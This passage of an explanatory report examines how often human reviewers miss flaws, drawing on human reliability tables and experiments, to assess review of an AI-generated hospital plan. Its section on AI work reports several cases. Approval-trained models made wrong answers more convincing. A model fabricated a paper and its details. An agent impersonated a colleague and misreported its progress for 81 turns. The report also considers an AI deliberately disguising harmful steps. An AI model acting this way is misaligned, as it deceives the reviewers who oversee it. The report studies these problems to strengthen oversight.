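An analyst who tends to overestimate everything would do better than this, because the same error on both tasks leaves their order unchanged. Even so, the calculation suggests which differences in THERP's checking table deserve some trust. The table's miss rate for a routine check is twice as high without written materials as with them, and that difference is too small for this kind of evidence to support. It is more credible that people miss fewer errors when they take a measurement, because the miss rate for that is a tenth of the rate for a routine check with written materials.

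Estimates that rank two review methods correctly can still exaggerate the benefit of switching between them. Suppose a hospital makes reviewers redo calculations instead of reading through them, and the tables predict that the miss rate will fall from 0.1 to 0.01. If the larger value is too high, as with ASEP, the true rates might be 0.03 and 0.01. The change would still help, but it would prevent two-thirds of the misses instead of nine-tenths. On a busy ward, that difference could affect whether the change is worth the staff time.

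### Whether analysts agree

In 2006, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* named two frequent criticisms of HRA, that practitioners treated human performance inconsistently and that the methods made different assumptions that could lead to different results. If only one team uses each method in a test, the test cannot show whether differences in the results come from the practitioners or from the methods' assumptions.

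The International HRA Empirical Study compared predictions with the performance of crews at the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway. Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) reported the pilot phase, and two further phases covered ruptured steam generator tubes and losses of feedwater. Different methods often gave very different human error probabilities for the same event. The study's main limitation was that only one team applied each method, with one exception, so if a team gave an unusual answer, the researchers usually could not tell whether another team using the same method would have given the same one.

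The US study was designed to test how closely teams using the same method agree. For most events, their human error probabilities (HEPs) were within about a factor of 10 of each other, though the two SPAR-H teams agreed less closely than teams using other methods. One of the largest disagreements arose because a team had misunderstood what counted as failure. The teams also differed widely on the easiest event, and Liao and colleagues suggest that the field has no agreed HEP for a task in generally good conditions.

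Agreement may be worse in ordinary practice. Some of the analysts had taken part in the international study or knew its results, and all the teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the training staff, which the analysts in the international study could not do.

A tenfold difference between estimates would be enough to change the hospital's decision. If one analyst gives the reviewer a miss rate of 0.05 and another gives 0.5, the chance that the 50-step plan contains an undetected flaw is 4.9% by the first estimate and 39% by the second.

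Liao and colleagues trace most of the disagreement between analysts using the same method to decisions that the method's instructions leave open. Analysts must decide how finely to divide a task, how serious each performance shaping factor is, and whether to assume someone will correct an error. Some leave out correction simply because they prefer a cautious estimate. When a method has no factor for something that clearly matters, analysts may stretch another factor to cover it, and they do not all choose the same one.

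Estimates of time can have a particularly large effect. The hospital's reviewer, for example, has two minutes to check each step. If an analyst estimates that a lookup step takes a median of 1.5 minutes, the reviewer has a 15% chance of running out of time. With the same formula, a median of 1.2 minutes gives 3%, and 1.8 minutes gives 35%. Two analysts who each timed a few reviews could easily differ by that much.

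### Context and category

Some critics think that better tables would not solve these problems because the tables classify the wrong thing. Ed Dougherty, an American reliability analyst, argued that "context is everything". His paper *Context and human reliability analysis* (1993) describes an incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in which operators did not follow an emergency procedure that no plant had ever used. They believed they could restore cooling another way, and they did. The regulator shut the plant down for 14 months over the violation, but the company later changed the procedure to match what the operators had done.

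An analyst working from a list of task types would record a failure to follow a procedure where Dougherty sees the best action available. Similarly, a reviewer might approve a step that breaks a hospital policy because they know the policy is out of date. Anyone checking the approval against the written policy would count it as a miss, even though the step may be right.

Dougherty also criticises the assumption that the reliability of a task follows from the reliability of its parts. THERP does not define how small the parts should be, so an analyst has no objective basis for deciding when to stop dividing the task. Step 12, for example, has the wrong retention period for X-ray images. The estimated miss rate for this error was 0.1 when the review was treated as a single check and 0.37 when it was divided into opening the policy and reading it correctly, and further division could change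 the estimate again.

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel proposed starting from the situation instead and asking what it would lead a person to do. When Dougherty was writing, this approach could not produce a probability. Dougherty also wanted to keep task analysis, and agreed with Swain that analysts have to study a plant's procedures to find the situations where errors are likely.

Several methods developed from the 1990s onwards were designed to take more account of context. According to Bell and Holroyd, nobody had validated these methods by 2009, and only one was in regular use, at the French electricity company that had developed it. The US study later tested ATHEANA, one of these methods. The two teams that used it were fairly consistent, and methods of this kind seemed to have some advantages in complex events. But Liao and colleagues found that a more detailed account did not necessarily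 produce a better HEP, partly because the analysts still had to decide how to turn it into a number. Analysts using simpler methods sometimes produced reasonable HEPs, especially for easy events, without identifying every source of difficulty.

The critics seem to be right about why predictions fail, since the teams that underestimated event 2A had often misunderstood the situation. There is much less evidence that considering context makes the estimates more accurate.

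Defenders of the older methods reply that a risk assessment can work with rough numbers. Bell and Holroyd consider these methods useful despite the criticisms. If one accident sequence is a thousand times as likely as another, a tenfold error will not change which one the plant should deal with first. If a risk is small enough to ignore even with a deliberately high estimate, analysts can set it aside and study only the remaining risks more closely. Liao and colleagues accept differences caused by this sort of caution if analysts explain their reasons and have a chance to refine the estimates that matter.

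The same approach can work for plan review. Suppose the hospital will accept a 5% chance of an undetected flaw in a 50-step plan. If no more than about 0.1% of steps are flawed, the plan meets this standard even if the reviewer misses every flaw, so the hospital doesn't need to know the miss rate. If 2% of steps are flawed, the miss rate has to be below about 0.05. That is half of THERP's value for a routine check with written materials and well inside its uncertainty bounds, so a rough estimate of the miss rate can't show whether the plan meets the standard.

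### The checking values

None of these tests shows whether checkers miss one error in ten. The precision figures from Kirwan's exercise are for whole methods, so they do not show how any one table performed. Gore and colleagues tested the performance of individuals and left out ASEP's procedure for estimating whether other crew members would help someone correct an error. In the US study, each crew passed or failed as a group. If one operator caught another's mistake in time, the crew passed, and the failure rates do not show how often this happened.

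In *Validating THERP* (2015), Shirley, Smidts and colleagues were still assessing what a full-scale validation of the method would involve, more than 30 years after the final THERP handbook. The tests therefore give only indirect support to the checking values, which probably relied heavily on expert judgement. Analysts using THERP as a whole can usually tell high-risk tasks from low-risk ones, but this could be true even if the checking table were badly wrong.

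Checking is also harder to test than most tasks because a checker can miss an error only when someone else has made one. If a second operator had checked all 4,071 tasks in the examinations, there would have been only 45 failures to catch. If the second operator had missed 5 of them, the observed miss rate would have been 11%, but the true rate could plausibly have been from about 4% to 24%.

### Data from training simulators

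Two newer databases could provide larger samples. The NRC developed SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application) with the company that runs a nuclear plant in Texas to record how crews perform during regular simulator training. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction), a framework for collecting data on operators' errors from simulator sessions.

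The main advantage of simulator records over incident reports is that they also include tasks that went well. A report of a wrongly set valve does not include how many times operators set that valve correctly, so analysts cannot calculate a human error probability (HEP) from it. Simulator records can provide counts of both errors and successes. They can also describe the conditions of each task in a standard way, which would let analysts estimate the effect of a performance shaping factor from counts instead of opinion.

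More records may not solve the problem of rare errors. If trained operators fail about 1% of tasks, as in the examinations, 100,000 records would include about 1,000 failures. Divided among 20 types of task and five levels of difficulty, that is an average of 10 for each combination. To learn about checking, researchers would also need to identify the failures that a colleague had a real chance to notice, which could be a small fraction of the total.

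Yang and Park's 2026 study of dependence also had very few joint failures to analyze, even though its operators were students, who make more errors than professionals.

Simulator data would in any case describe control room crews, who work from procedures and displays they know well. A crew member who reads back a valve number can check it against the display. The hospital's reviewer can make a similar check on the retention period in step 12, but not on the laboratory's analysers in step 41. Researchers can get more direct evidence about reviewers by planting errors in documents, software or medication orders and counting how many of them people find.

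## What experiments show reviewers miss

A seeded flaw is an error that researchers plant, so they know how many there are to find. They can give each reviewer several, which avoids the shortage of failures in control room records. The tests most like plan review come from medical journals, spreadsheets and software, where people check someone else's long, complicated work for flaws.

### Referees of medical papers

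Journals ask experts, called referees, to assess papers before publishing them. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who responded pointed out two of the errors on average, a miss rate of about 75%. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a scholarly review. About one in six found none. Hiding the authors' names or making referees sign their reports did not change how many errors they found.

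*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyses a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* referees. All received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. They had three weeks to review a paper and knew it was part of a study. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed 71%, 70% and 67%. Some had training after the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference.

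These miss rates count every error that a referee did not report. A referee who finds one fatal error may see no point in listing the other eight, so some "missed" errors may be ones the referee noticed or would have found by reading on. The hospital's reviewer can't stop early, because they have to approve or reject every step.

The error that referees found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the referees who recommended rejecting a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. Stopping early does not explain why most of the referees who were willing to let the paper through failed to report this error. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that referees are especially likely to miss errors concerning the context of a study. The flaw in step 41 also depends on context, since shutting down the old database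 is a problem only because of equipment elsewhere in the hospital.

Referees also overlook things in real papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials, meaning missing information such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Checklists set out what such a paper should contain, so finding a deficiency can be much like checking a step in a plan against a written requirement. The 80% miss rate suggests that a written requirement helps little unless reviewers actually compare the work with it.

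Reminding reviewers to check for missing information may not be enough. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for referees. In two of them, covering 421 manuscripts, emails reminding referees to check the items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how complete the reporting was. This measures misses only indirectly, because a referee may have asked for the missing information without getting it. Cochrane also found that training may slightly improve referees' ability to detect errors, which agrees with the *BMJ* trial.

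### Spreadsheets and software

Spreadsheet research has found that people are far worse at finding existing errors than at avoiding new ones. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) estimates that people make an error in 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing a line of code or doing a calculation. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people inspecting spreadsheets missed 40% of the errors on average. Proofreaders missed 19% of simple spelling errors and 34% of more complex ones.

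In the studies Panko cites, a single person inspecting software missed between 60% and 80% of the errors. In other summaries, the miss rate for software is closer to the one for spreadsheets, so the difference between the two may come from which experiments each summary includes.

Miss rates vary widely from one error to another. In an experiment with 14 errors in a spreadsheet, experienced developers missed even the simplest ones more than 40% of the time. They missed seven of the errors more than 60% of the time, and three more than 90%. Nobody found all 14. An average miss rate from one spreadsheet would therefore be a poor guide to another with a different mixture of errors.

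Panko singles out omissions as particularly hard to detect, especially when someone leaves out a necessary part of a calculation because they misunderstood the situation. In one experiment, participants had to work out the cost of building walls, and many forgot to include the number of workers in a crew or hours in a day. A reader who checks every formula in such a spreadsheet may find each one correct as written. Step 41 has the same kind of flaw, because the plan lacks a necessary step to redirect the laboratory's analysers.

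Experience seems to help less than one might expect. Galletta and colleagues found in 1993 that people with more spreadsheet experience finished an inspection sooner but did not find more errors. Other experiments with the same spreadsheet gave roughly the same results regardless of who inspected it. THERP's multipliers likewise never make a novice's HEP more than twice that of experienced staff.

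Panko argues that people overestimate how well they check because they remember the errors they caught and don't know about the ones they missed. If the hospital's reviewer finds a wrong date in step 8 and a missing password in step 19, they may well feel that the review was thorough, even if they missed three flaws in the other 48 steps.

Miss rates this high would make review a weak safeguard for the hospital. Without review, 64% of its plans would contain at least one flaw. If the reviewer missed 40% of flaws, 33% of plans would still contain at least one. If the reviewer missed 70%, as the *BMJ*'s referees did, 51% of plans would.

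### Checking in groups and in pairs

In one spreadsheet experiment, participants first worked alone and found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three, and the groups found 83%. If the three people's misses had been independent, a group would have missed 0.37³, or 5%, of the errors instead of 17%.

THERP's equation for high dependence comes very close to the observed result. It raises the miss rate of the second and third inspectors from 0.37 to 0.685:

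0.37 × 0.685 × 0.685 = 0.17

An analyst might not have chosen high dependence for people who inspected the spreadsheet separately. They could not have influenced one another during the inspection, so they most likely missed the same errors because some were hard for everyone to find. When the groups met, they pooled the errors their members had already found but found no new ones, and one group left out an error that a member had found. A hospital that wants several opinions on a plan could probably collect written comments from three reviewers and skip the meeting.

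A second nurse often has to check a medicine before a hospital patient receives it. In a 2021 study, Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital. The nurses followed the rules on mandatory double-checks more than 90% of the time, but the two checks were truly independent in only 1% of administrations, according to *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an overview by the consultancy Human Reliability.

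In an independent check, the second nurse works out what the patient should receive without hearing the first nurse's answer. More often, the first nurse asks something like "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?", which tells the second nurse what to expect. The overview was written by someone who used to observe hospital wards as a researcher and recalls nurses joking about the "goldfish check". One nurse held up a bag of clear fluid from across the room, and at that distance a colleague could confirm only that it had no goldfish in it.

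Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between mandatory double-checks and medication errors. If second checkers caught half of the errors that reached them, as THERP's 0.5 implies, there should be about half as many errors after a double-check. However, the checks were not assigned at random. Rules probably require double-checks for medicines that are difficult to prepare, which could hide a benefit.

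Errors were slightly but significantly less common when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that did not require it. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have noticed something odd, and THERP gives a lower miss rate when something has alerted the checker. But nurses who ask for optional checks may also be more careful, in which case the second check accounts for less of the difference.

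A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking medicines led to fewer errors than single checking. A 2023 review by McMullan and colleagues found only nine quantitative studies of double-checking outside healthcare. In two aviation studies, two pilots were no better than one at detecting automation failures. Four psychology experiments had mixed results, with pairs sometimes finding more surface errors and individuals finding more errors that depended on context. Most of the nine studies were small and used students, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

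These studies compared one checker with two but did not count how many of the first checker's misses the second caught, so they do not give a miss rate for the second checker. They still give the hospital a reason to keep its two reviewers apart until both have finished. For instance, it could hide the first reviewer's decisions from the second and require each to record which line of the retention policy they compared with step 12.

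### When flaws are rare

Each test paper given to the *BMJ*'s referees contained 14 errors, whereas a 50-step plan for the hospital contains one flaw on average. Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in simulated baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists many other searches with the same pattern, such as looking for road hazards.

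The effect also occurs among specialists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested professional mammogram readers. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where few patients have cancer, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common.

To explain this, psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence to report one. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while the change in sensitivity was small and not statistically significant. The true shift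 may be smaller, because less precise studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

To estimate how such a shift could affect the hospital's reviewer, suppose that each step raises some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer rejects it if that suspicion exceeds a threshold. For sound steps, suspicion follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For flawed steps, the curve has the same width but a higher mean. A false alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at 1.645, and with that threshold, a miss rate of 10% puts the mean for flawed steps at 2.926.

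Now suppose that after months of mostly sound steps, the reviewer's threshold rises by 0.8, to 2.445. This number is invented for the illustration. If Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the new rates are:

miss rate = Φ(2.445 − 2.926) = 0.32

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(2.445) = 0.007

| Over 1,000 steps, 20 of them flawed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed steps that the reviewer passes | 2 | 6.3 |
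| Sound steps that the reviewer rejects | 49 | 7.1 |
| Correct decisions | 94.9% | 98.7% |

The reviewer now misses three times as many flaws but makes far fewer mistakes overall. Colleagues would also notice that the reviewer has stopped delaying their work for no reason. A manager who looked only at the percentage of correct decisions or the number of complaints would conclude that the reviewer had improved.

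At 2%, the hospital's rate of flawed steps is well within the range where the effect occurs. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had target rates between 2% and 5%. But the rate of each type of flaw may matter more than the overall rate. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players seemed to respond to how common each type of item was. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the hospital's 2% consisted of 20 equally common types of flaw, each type would appear in only 0.1% of steps.

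It is less clear whether rarity has the same effect on reading and reasoning. In one experiment, people handled 300 emails in a simulated office job. Cyberattacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they made up 5% or 20%. Handling email is closer to plan review than screening baggage is, but recognising a suspicious email takes less reasoning than foreseeing what will happen when a database shuts down.

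People who classify one thing at a time can show the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who received no feedback became more willing to put borderline cases in a category as it became rarer, while those who received feedback became less willing. When people judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face, rarity made them miss more mismatches only if they learned after each answer whether it was right. In searches, too, the shift was larger when people received feedback after every answer.

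Feedback in a hospital is slower and more one-sided. A reviewer who rejects a sound step will probably hear from annoyed colleagues the same day, but if they approve the wrong retention period for X-ray images, nobody may notice for seven years. This would tend to teach the reviewer to object less often. In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, feedback that exaggerated people's misses had the opposite effect, leading them to report too many cancers.

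When errors are rare, it seems reasonable to expect reviewers to miss a somewhat larger share of them in lookup steps, where they search for a mismatch. For judgement steps, it is uncertain whether rarity raises or lowers the miss rate. An analyst who raises THERP's 0.1 miss probability to account for rarity also risks counting its effect twice.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove by making people slow down or look harder. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review several failed attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and neither did filming them or using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Results for having two people search were mixed. Becker and colleagues had more success when they added extra targets and told people afterwards whether they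 had found them, but mainly for real targets that resembled the extra ones.

### Reviewing the work of AI systems

People may find it harder to judge a language model's work than a colleague's, partly because developers train many models on human approval, which leads the models to produce more answers that people rate highly. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing, giving evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After the models had this training, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems. The models did not become better at the tasks.

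Those models are long out of date, so the size of the increase is no guide to current systems. But the mechanism could affect any system whose developers reward it for winning approval. If a hospital used its reviewers' approvals to train the AI system that writes its plans, the system might learn to write steps that look right to those reviewers. The miss rate could then rise even if the reviewers were as careful as before.

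People also tend to check less when they believe someone or something else is already checking. In three of the studies that McMullan and colleagues reviewed, participants supervised an automated system in simulated chemical manufacturing. People working in pairs cross-checked the system less than people working alone and detected fewer of its failures. If the hospital adds a second reviewer, each reviewer may check less because they are relying on their colleague as well as the AI system.

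Human Reliability provides an example of over-reliance from its own work. Its overview's author used a language model to help find and summarise research. The model invented a paper on checking in the nuclear industry, complete with authors, a journal and page numbers. When the author asked about the paper, the model gave a detailed account of its method and results, and the paper went into the published overview. A reader later looked for it and couldn't find it. A single case can't give a miss rate, but this one shows how someone can miss a flaw that is easy to check, since the author could have looked for the paper in the journal instead of asking the model about it. The error is also a reason to treat the overview's other summaries with some caution.

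The hospital's reviewer could make the same mistake with step 12. If they ask the AI system whether the policy allows X-ray images to be deleted after seven years, it may confirm its own error and quote a policy that does not exist. The answer would look like a second source and make the reviewer more confident, though they would have learned nothing new about the policy.

AI systems often fail to use contrary evidence too. In 72% of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run and became visible much later.

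In one case, the user told an agent to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw only those reports would have found nothing wrong with them. The evidence was in the earlier steps, so a reviewer who approves steps singly or in small batches needs to see those too. Wang and colleagues did not test human reviewers, so the figures cannot be converted into a miss rate for people.

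As AI systems improve and flaws become rarer, reviewers may miss a larger share of them. Suppose that a new model reduces the share of flawed steps from 2% to 0.2%, and that the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 30% as a result. Undetected flaws would fall from 2 to 0.6 in every 1,000 steps. The hospital would still be much better off, but if it had assumed a constant miss rate, it would have expected only 0.2.

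### The measured rates compared with the tables

THERP's value for a routine check with written materials is 0.1, with bounds of 0.02 and 0.5. The proofreaders' miss rates of 0.19 and 0.34 and the spreadsheet average of 0.4 are above 0.1 but within the bounds. The rates for referees and for software are above the upper bound. Only about 5% of workplaces should be above it, so this many high results suggest either that 0.1 is too low for reading complicated work or that this kind of reading is not the task in the table. The second explanation seems more likely, because a referee has to work out what could be wrong, while a checker who compares a valve with a list knows exactly what to look for.

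The spreadsheet and referee experiments cannot test THERP's 0.01 for active measurement, because inspecting a spreadsheet differs from recalculating its results from scratch. Panko mentions a 1998 exercise that came closer, in which someone reproduced two spreadsheets in a financial modelling language and found errors in 2.2% and 2.5% of the cells. Nobody had seeded those spreadsheets with known errors, so there is no way to tell how many errors went undetected.

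The measured miss rates also can't be ranked with much confidence. Researchers choose which flaws to plant, and could raise or lower the miss rate by choosing harder or easier ones. People who know they are in an experiment may review more carefully than they would in their ordinary work. Many of these results also don't include a false alarm rate to compare with the miss rate.

| Kind of review | Share of flaws missed | Main obstacle to a direct comparison |
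|---|---|---|
| Proofreading for simple spelling errors | 19% | Readers know the correct spelling of most words |
| Proofreading for more complex spelling errors | 34% | As above, though the errors are harder to see |
| Inspecting a spreadsheet alone | 40% on average; over 90% for the hardest errors in one experiment | Depends heavily on which errors are present |
| Inspecting a spreadsheet in groups of three | 17% | Members pooled what they had found alone |
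| Inspecting software alone | 60–80% | Summaries disagree about the typical rate |
| Refereeing a paper with eight added errors | About 75% | Nearly half of the referees did not respond |
| Refereeing papers with nine major errors | 67–71% | Referees may not report every error they notice |
| Finding reporting deficiencies in real trials | About 80% | No one planted the deficiencies, and referees may have had other priorities |
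| Searching images for tools | 7% when half contain one; 30% when 1% do | People look for a visible object and do not have to read |
| Reading mammograms | 12% when cancers are common; 30% in the clinic | The clinic differs from the test in more than how rare cancers are |
| Screening baggage in a game | 8% for items appearing over 1% of the time; 73% for those under 0.15% | Players risk nothing by missing an item |
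| Double-checking medicines | Not measured | Studies compared error rates with and without a second check |

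## Deciding which steps of an AI-generated plan the tables fit

Most of the measured miss rates are above THERP's 0.1 for a routine check with written materials, possibly because referees and spreadsheet inspectors were not doing the task in the table. The hospital's analyst therefore has to decide which plan steps are close enough to that task for the tabled values to apply. The argument for using the values has three premises:

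1. Reviewing a plan step is a checking task.
2. Checking tasks of the same type have similar human error probabilities (HEPs).
3. Adjusting for performance shaping factors takes care of the remaining differences.

### How well the premises hold

Bell and Swain's procedure follows the same reasoning. They name "performing a check of another's work" as a type of task and let analysts use the HEP of a similar task, adjusted for the circumstances.

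Borrowing data from other industries is normal in HRA. The NRC developed IDHEAS-ECA partly from non-nuclear operating records and published experiments. By the same reasoning, data on reactor crews might help estimate the miss rate of a hospital's reviewer. But the NRC drew on many datasets, while the hospital would depend on a single table whose values probably came largely from expert judgement.

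The table fits a step only if the reviewer does the same kind of work as the checkers in the table, even though every plan review is nominally a checking task. It fits step 12, which sets the retention period for X-ray images, because the reviewer compares a number with a document. Step 41 shuts down the old database, so the reviewer has to predict what will happen elsewhere in the hospital, which the checkers in the table did not have to do.

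The nuclear industry has separate guidance for work of this second kind. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, cites an industry document on preventing and catching errors by engineers and other "knowledge workers", who use theoretical knowledge to create new information. Planning a move of patient records and judging whether the plan will succeed are both knowledge work in this sense. The separate guidance suggests that the industry considered its advice for operators insufficient for knowledge work, though it does not prove that the error rates differ.

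In the spreadsheet experiment, people missed some errors about twice as often as others in the same file, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that similar checks have similar HEPs. THERP's error factor of 5 allows a 25-fold range, so the premise can still hold if "similar" is defined loosely enough, but it is then less informative about any one reviewer. HRA can be difficult to transfer even between reactors. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) warn in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors* that small modular reactors and microreactors create new challenges for HRA because their design, operating context and available information differ from those of conventional plants.

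Adjustment works best when a condition makes the same task harder. Doubling 0.1 can represent a tired checker who has the right document, but no multiplier is designed for a checker who has nothing to compare the work with. Even for conditions the methods cover, the estimates for step 41 ranged from 0.03 to 1.

### The conditions behind the handbook's values

Bell and Swain list the conditions under which the handbook's values hold unless it states otherwise. They also limit the kinds of error they cover.

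| Condition or limit | Review of the hospital's plan |
|---|---|
| Licensed, qualified staff with at least six months in their present job | There is no licence for reviewing AI-generated plans, and six months in IT may teach someone nothing about the laboratory |
| Normal operation and an optimal level of stress | Moving patient records is unusual but not an emergency; the reviewer may be short of time |
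| Administrative control that is about average for the industry | Plan review is too new to have a known average |
| Adequate lighting, noise levels and comfort, with no protective clothing | An ordinary office meets this |
| Mostly actions that follow rules, with little information on errors of interpretation | Lookup and recomputation steps fit; judgement steps do not |
| No sabotage | Reasonable to assume of the reviewer, but it leaves open how the AI system behaves |

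THERP has multipliers for stress and inexperience. It is harder to adjust for administrative control, which is how firmly management makes people follow procedures. Bell and Swain say there are no absolute guidelines for judging whether a plant is normal for its industry, and that analysts learn to judge this by seeing several plants in operation. Few analysts are likely to have watched several organisations review AI-generated plans.

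The exclusion of sabotage still allows for some deliberate shortcuts. Bell and Swain assume that people who depart from a procedure do so because they think their own way is better or the procedure is unnecessary. A reviewer who approves step 12 without opening the retention policy, because the AI system is usually right, departs from procedure in this way. The checking table has no separate value for how often reviewers do this.

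### Steps with no standard of correctness

Someone checking a valve knows, or can read, what position it should be in. In a nuclear risk assessment, the system analysts define success and failure. *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014) describes the approach as top-down, because analysts start with a list of the hardware failures that matter and work out which of them a person could cause.

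The hospital's reviewer gets no such list. The plan covers what to do at step 41 but not what could go wrong, so the reviewer has to think of the possible failures before looking for them.

Without a standard, it can also be unclear what counts as a miss. Suppose two managers go through 100 judgement steps. The first considers 4 flawed, and the second considers those 4 and another 4 flawed, perhaps because they disagree about how much training staff need on the new system. If a reviewer rejects 3 of the 4 steps both managers consider flawed and approves the other 97, the reviewer's miss rate is 25% by the first manager's count and 63% by the second's.

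Recomputation steps are easier in this respect, because the reviewer's own calculation supplies the standard.

### Flaws outside the reviewer's knowledge

Taking more care reduces misreadings but has little effect on errors caused by missing knowledge. An operator who misreads a gauge will probably read it correctly on a second try, but a reviewer who has never heard of the laboratory's blood analysers can reread step 41 ten times and approve it every time.

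A simple formula separates the two:

miss rate = u + (1 − u) × m

Here u is the share of flaws that depend on something the reviewer does not know and will not find out, and m is the miss rate for all other flaws. If u is 0.4 and m is 0.1, the overall miss rate is 0.46. If the hospital halves m by giving the reviewer more time and a quieter office, the overall miss rate falls only to 0.43. If the hospital instead supplies half of the missing knowledge, u falls to 0.2 and the overall miss rate to 0.28.

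Most performance shaping factors, such as stress and time pressure, affect m. Methods that include missing knowledge usually treat it as one more multiplier, which can greatly understate its effect. THERP's requirement of six months' experience doesn't ensure that a reviewer has the relevant knowledge. An operator who spends six months in a control room learns about the equipment they will be checking, but someone could work in hospital IT for ten years without learning where the analysers send their results.

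An average miss rate can also be misleading here. If one hospital employee in five knows about the analysers, a reviewer chosen at random will miss the flaw at least 80% of the time. But the four who don't know will almost always miss it, and the fifth may well catch it. The average depends more on how many employees know about the analysers than on how carefully they review.

Reviewers can sometimes recognise that they don't know enough and phone other departments. The formula allows for this, because u includes only facts that the reviewer will not find out. THERP has no value for how often people realise they need to ask, but the hospital can rely less on reviewers realising this by requiring each affected department to approve the plan.

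### Flaws that look right

Xiao and colleagues, following the psychologist James Reason, distinguish slips, which are errors in carrying out an action, from mistakes, which are errors in planning it. An operator who slips might turn the valve next to the right one, and the result may look odd to anyone who knows the procedure. A planning mistake, however, can produce a step that fits well with everything around it. The flaws in an AI-generated plan are planning mistakes, and the AI system can also produce a fluent explanation of why each step is correct.

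Processing a plan before the reviewer sees it can make the remaining flaws even more plausible. Suppose an AI system's first drafts contain 50 obvious flaws, of which the reviewer would miss 2%, and 50 plausible ones, of which the reviewer would miss 18%. An automatic check then removes 90% of the obvious flaws but only 10% of the plausible ones.

| | Obvious flaws | Plausible flaws | Flaws the reviewer misses | Miss rate |
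|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the automatic check | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10% |
| After the automatic check | 5 | 45 | 8.2 | 16.4% |

The check removes half of the flaws but prevents only 18% of the misses. An analyst who still used a miss rate of 10% would expect 5 misses instead of 8.2. Training a model on human approval could have a similar effect, and evaluators in one experiment accepted more wrong answers after such training.

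This kind of selection also occurs in nuclear plants, where operators notice and correct many of their own obvious slips before anyone checks their work. THERP's values may therefore already reflect errors that are harder than average to see. But operators don't make several errors and present the most convincing one, while an AI system that writes several plans and submits the one another model rates most highly comes closer to doing that.

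If an AI system deliberately disguised a harmful step, because of its training or because someone had tampered with the system, the step would fall outside the kinds of error that Bell and Swain consider. The rate at which checkers notice unintentional errors is a poor guide to how often they would notice a step designed to get past them.

### Flaws in the combination of steps

Suppose step 15 suspends the nightly backup so it won't slow the copying, and step 33 deletes a spare copy of the records to free up space. Either step alone would be harmless, but together they leave the hospital with only one copy of its records for a night. A reviewer who considers each step separately could correctly find nothing wrong with either.

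A 50-step plan has 1,225 pairs of steps and 19,600 combinations of three. At two minutes per pair, a reviewer would need about 41 hours to consider the pairs alone.

THERP's event trees cannot represent this kind of flaw. In Bell and Swain's trees, the path on which a person does every task correctly ends in success. But in the backup example, the plan still fails even if the reviewer judges each step correctly in isolation.

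The earlier whole-plan calculations also omit such flaws, because they count only flawed steps. With a miss rate of 10%, the chance that a plan contained an undetected flaw was 9.5%. If 5% of plans also contain a dangerous combination, and the reviewer always misses it, the chance rises to 14%.

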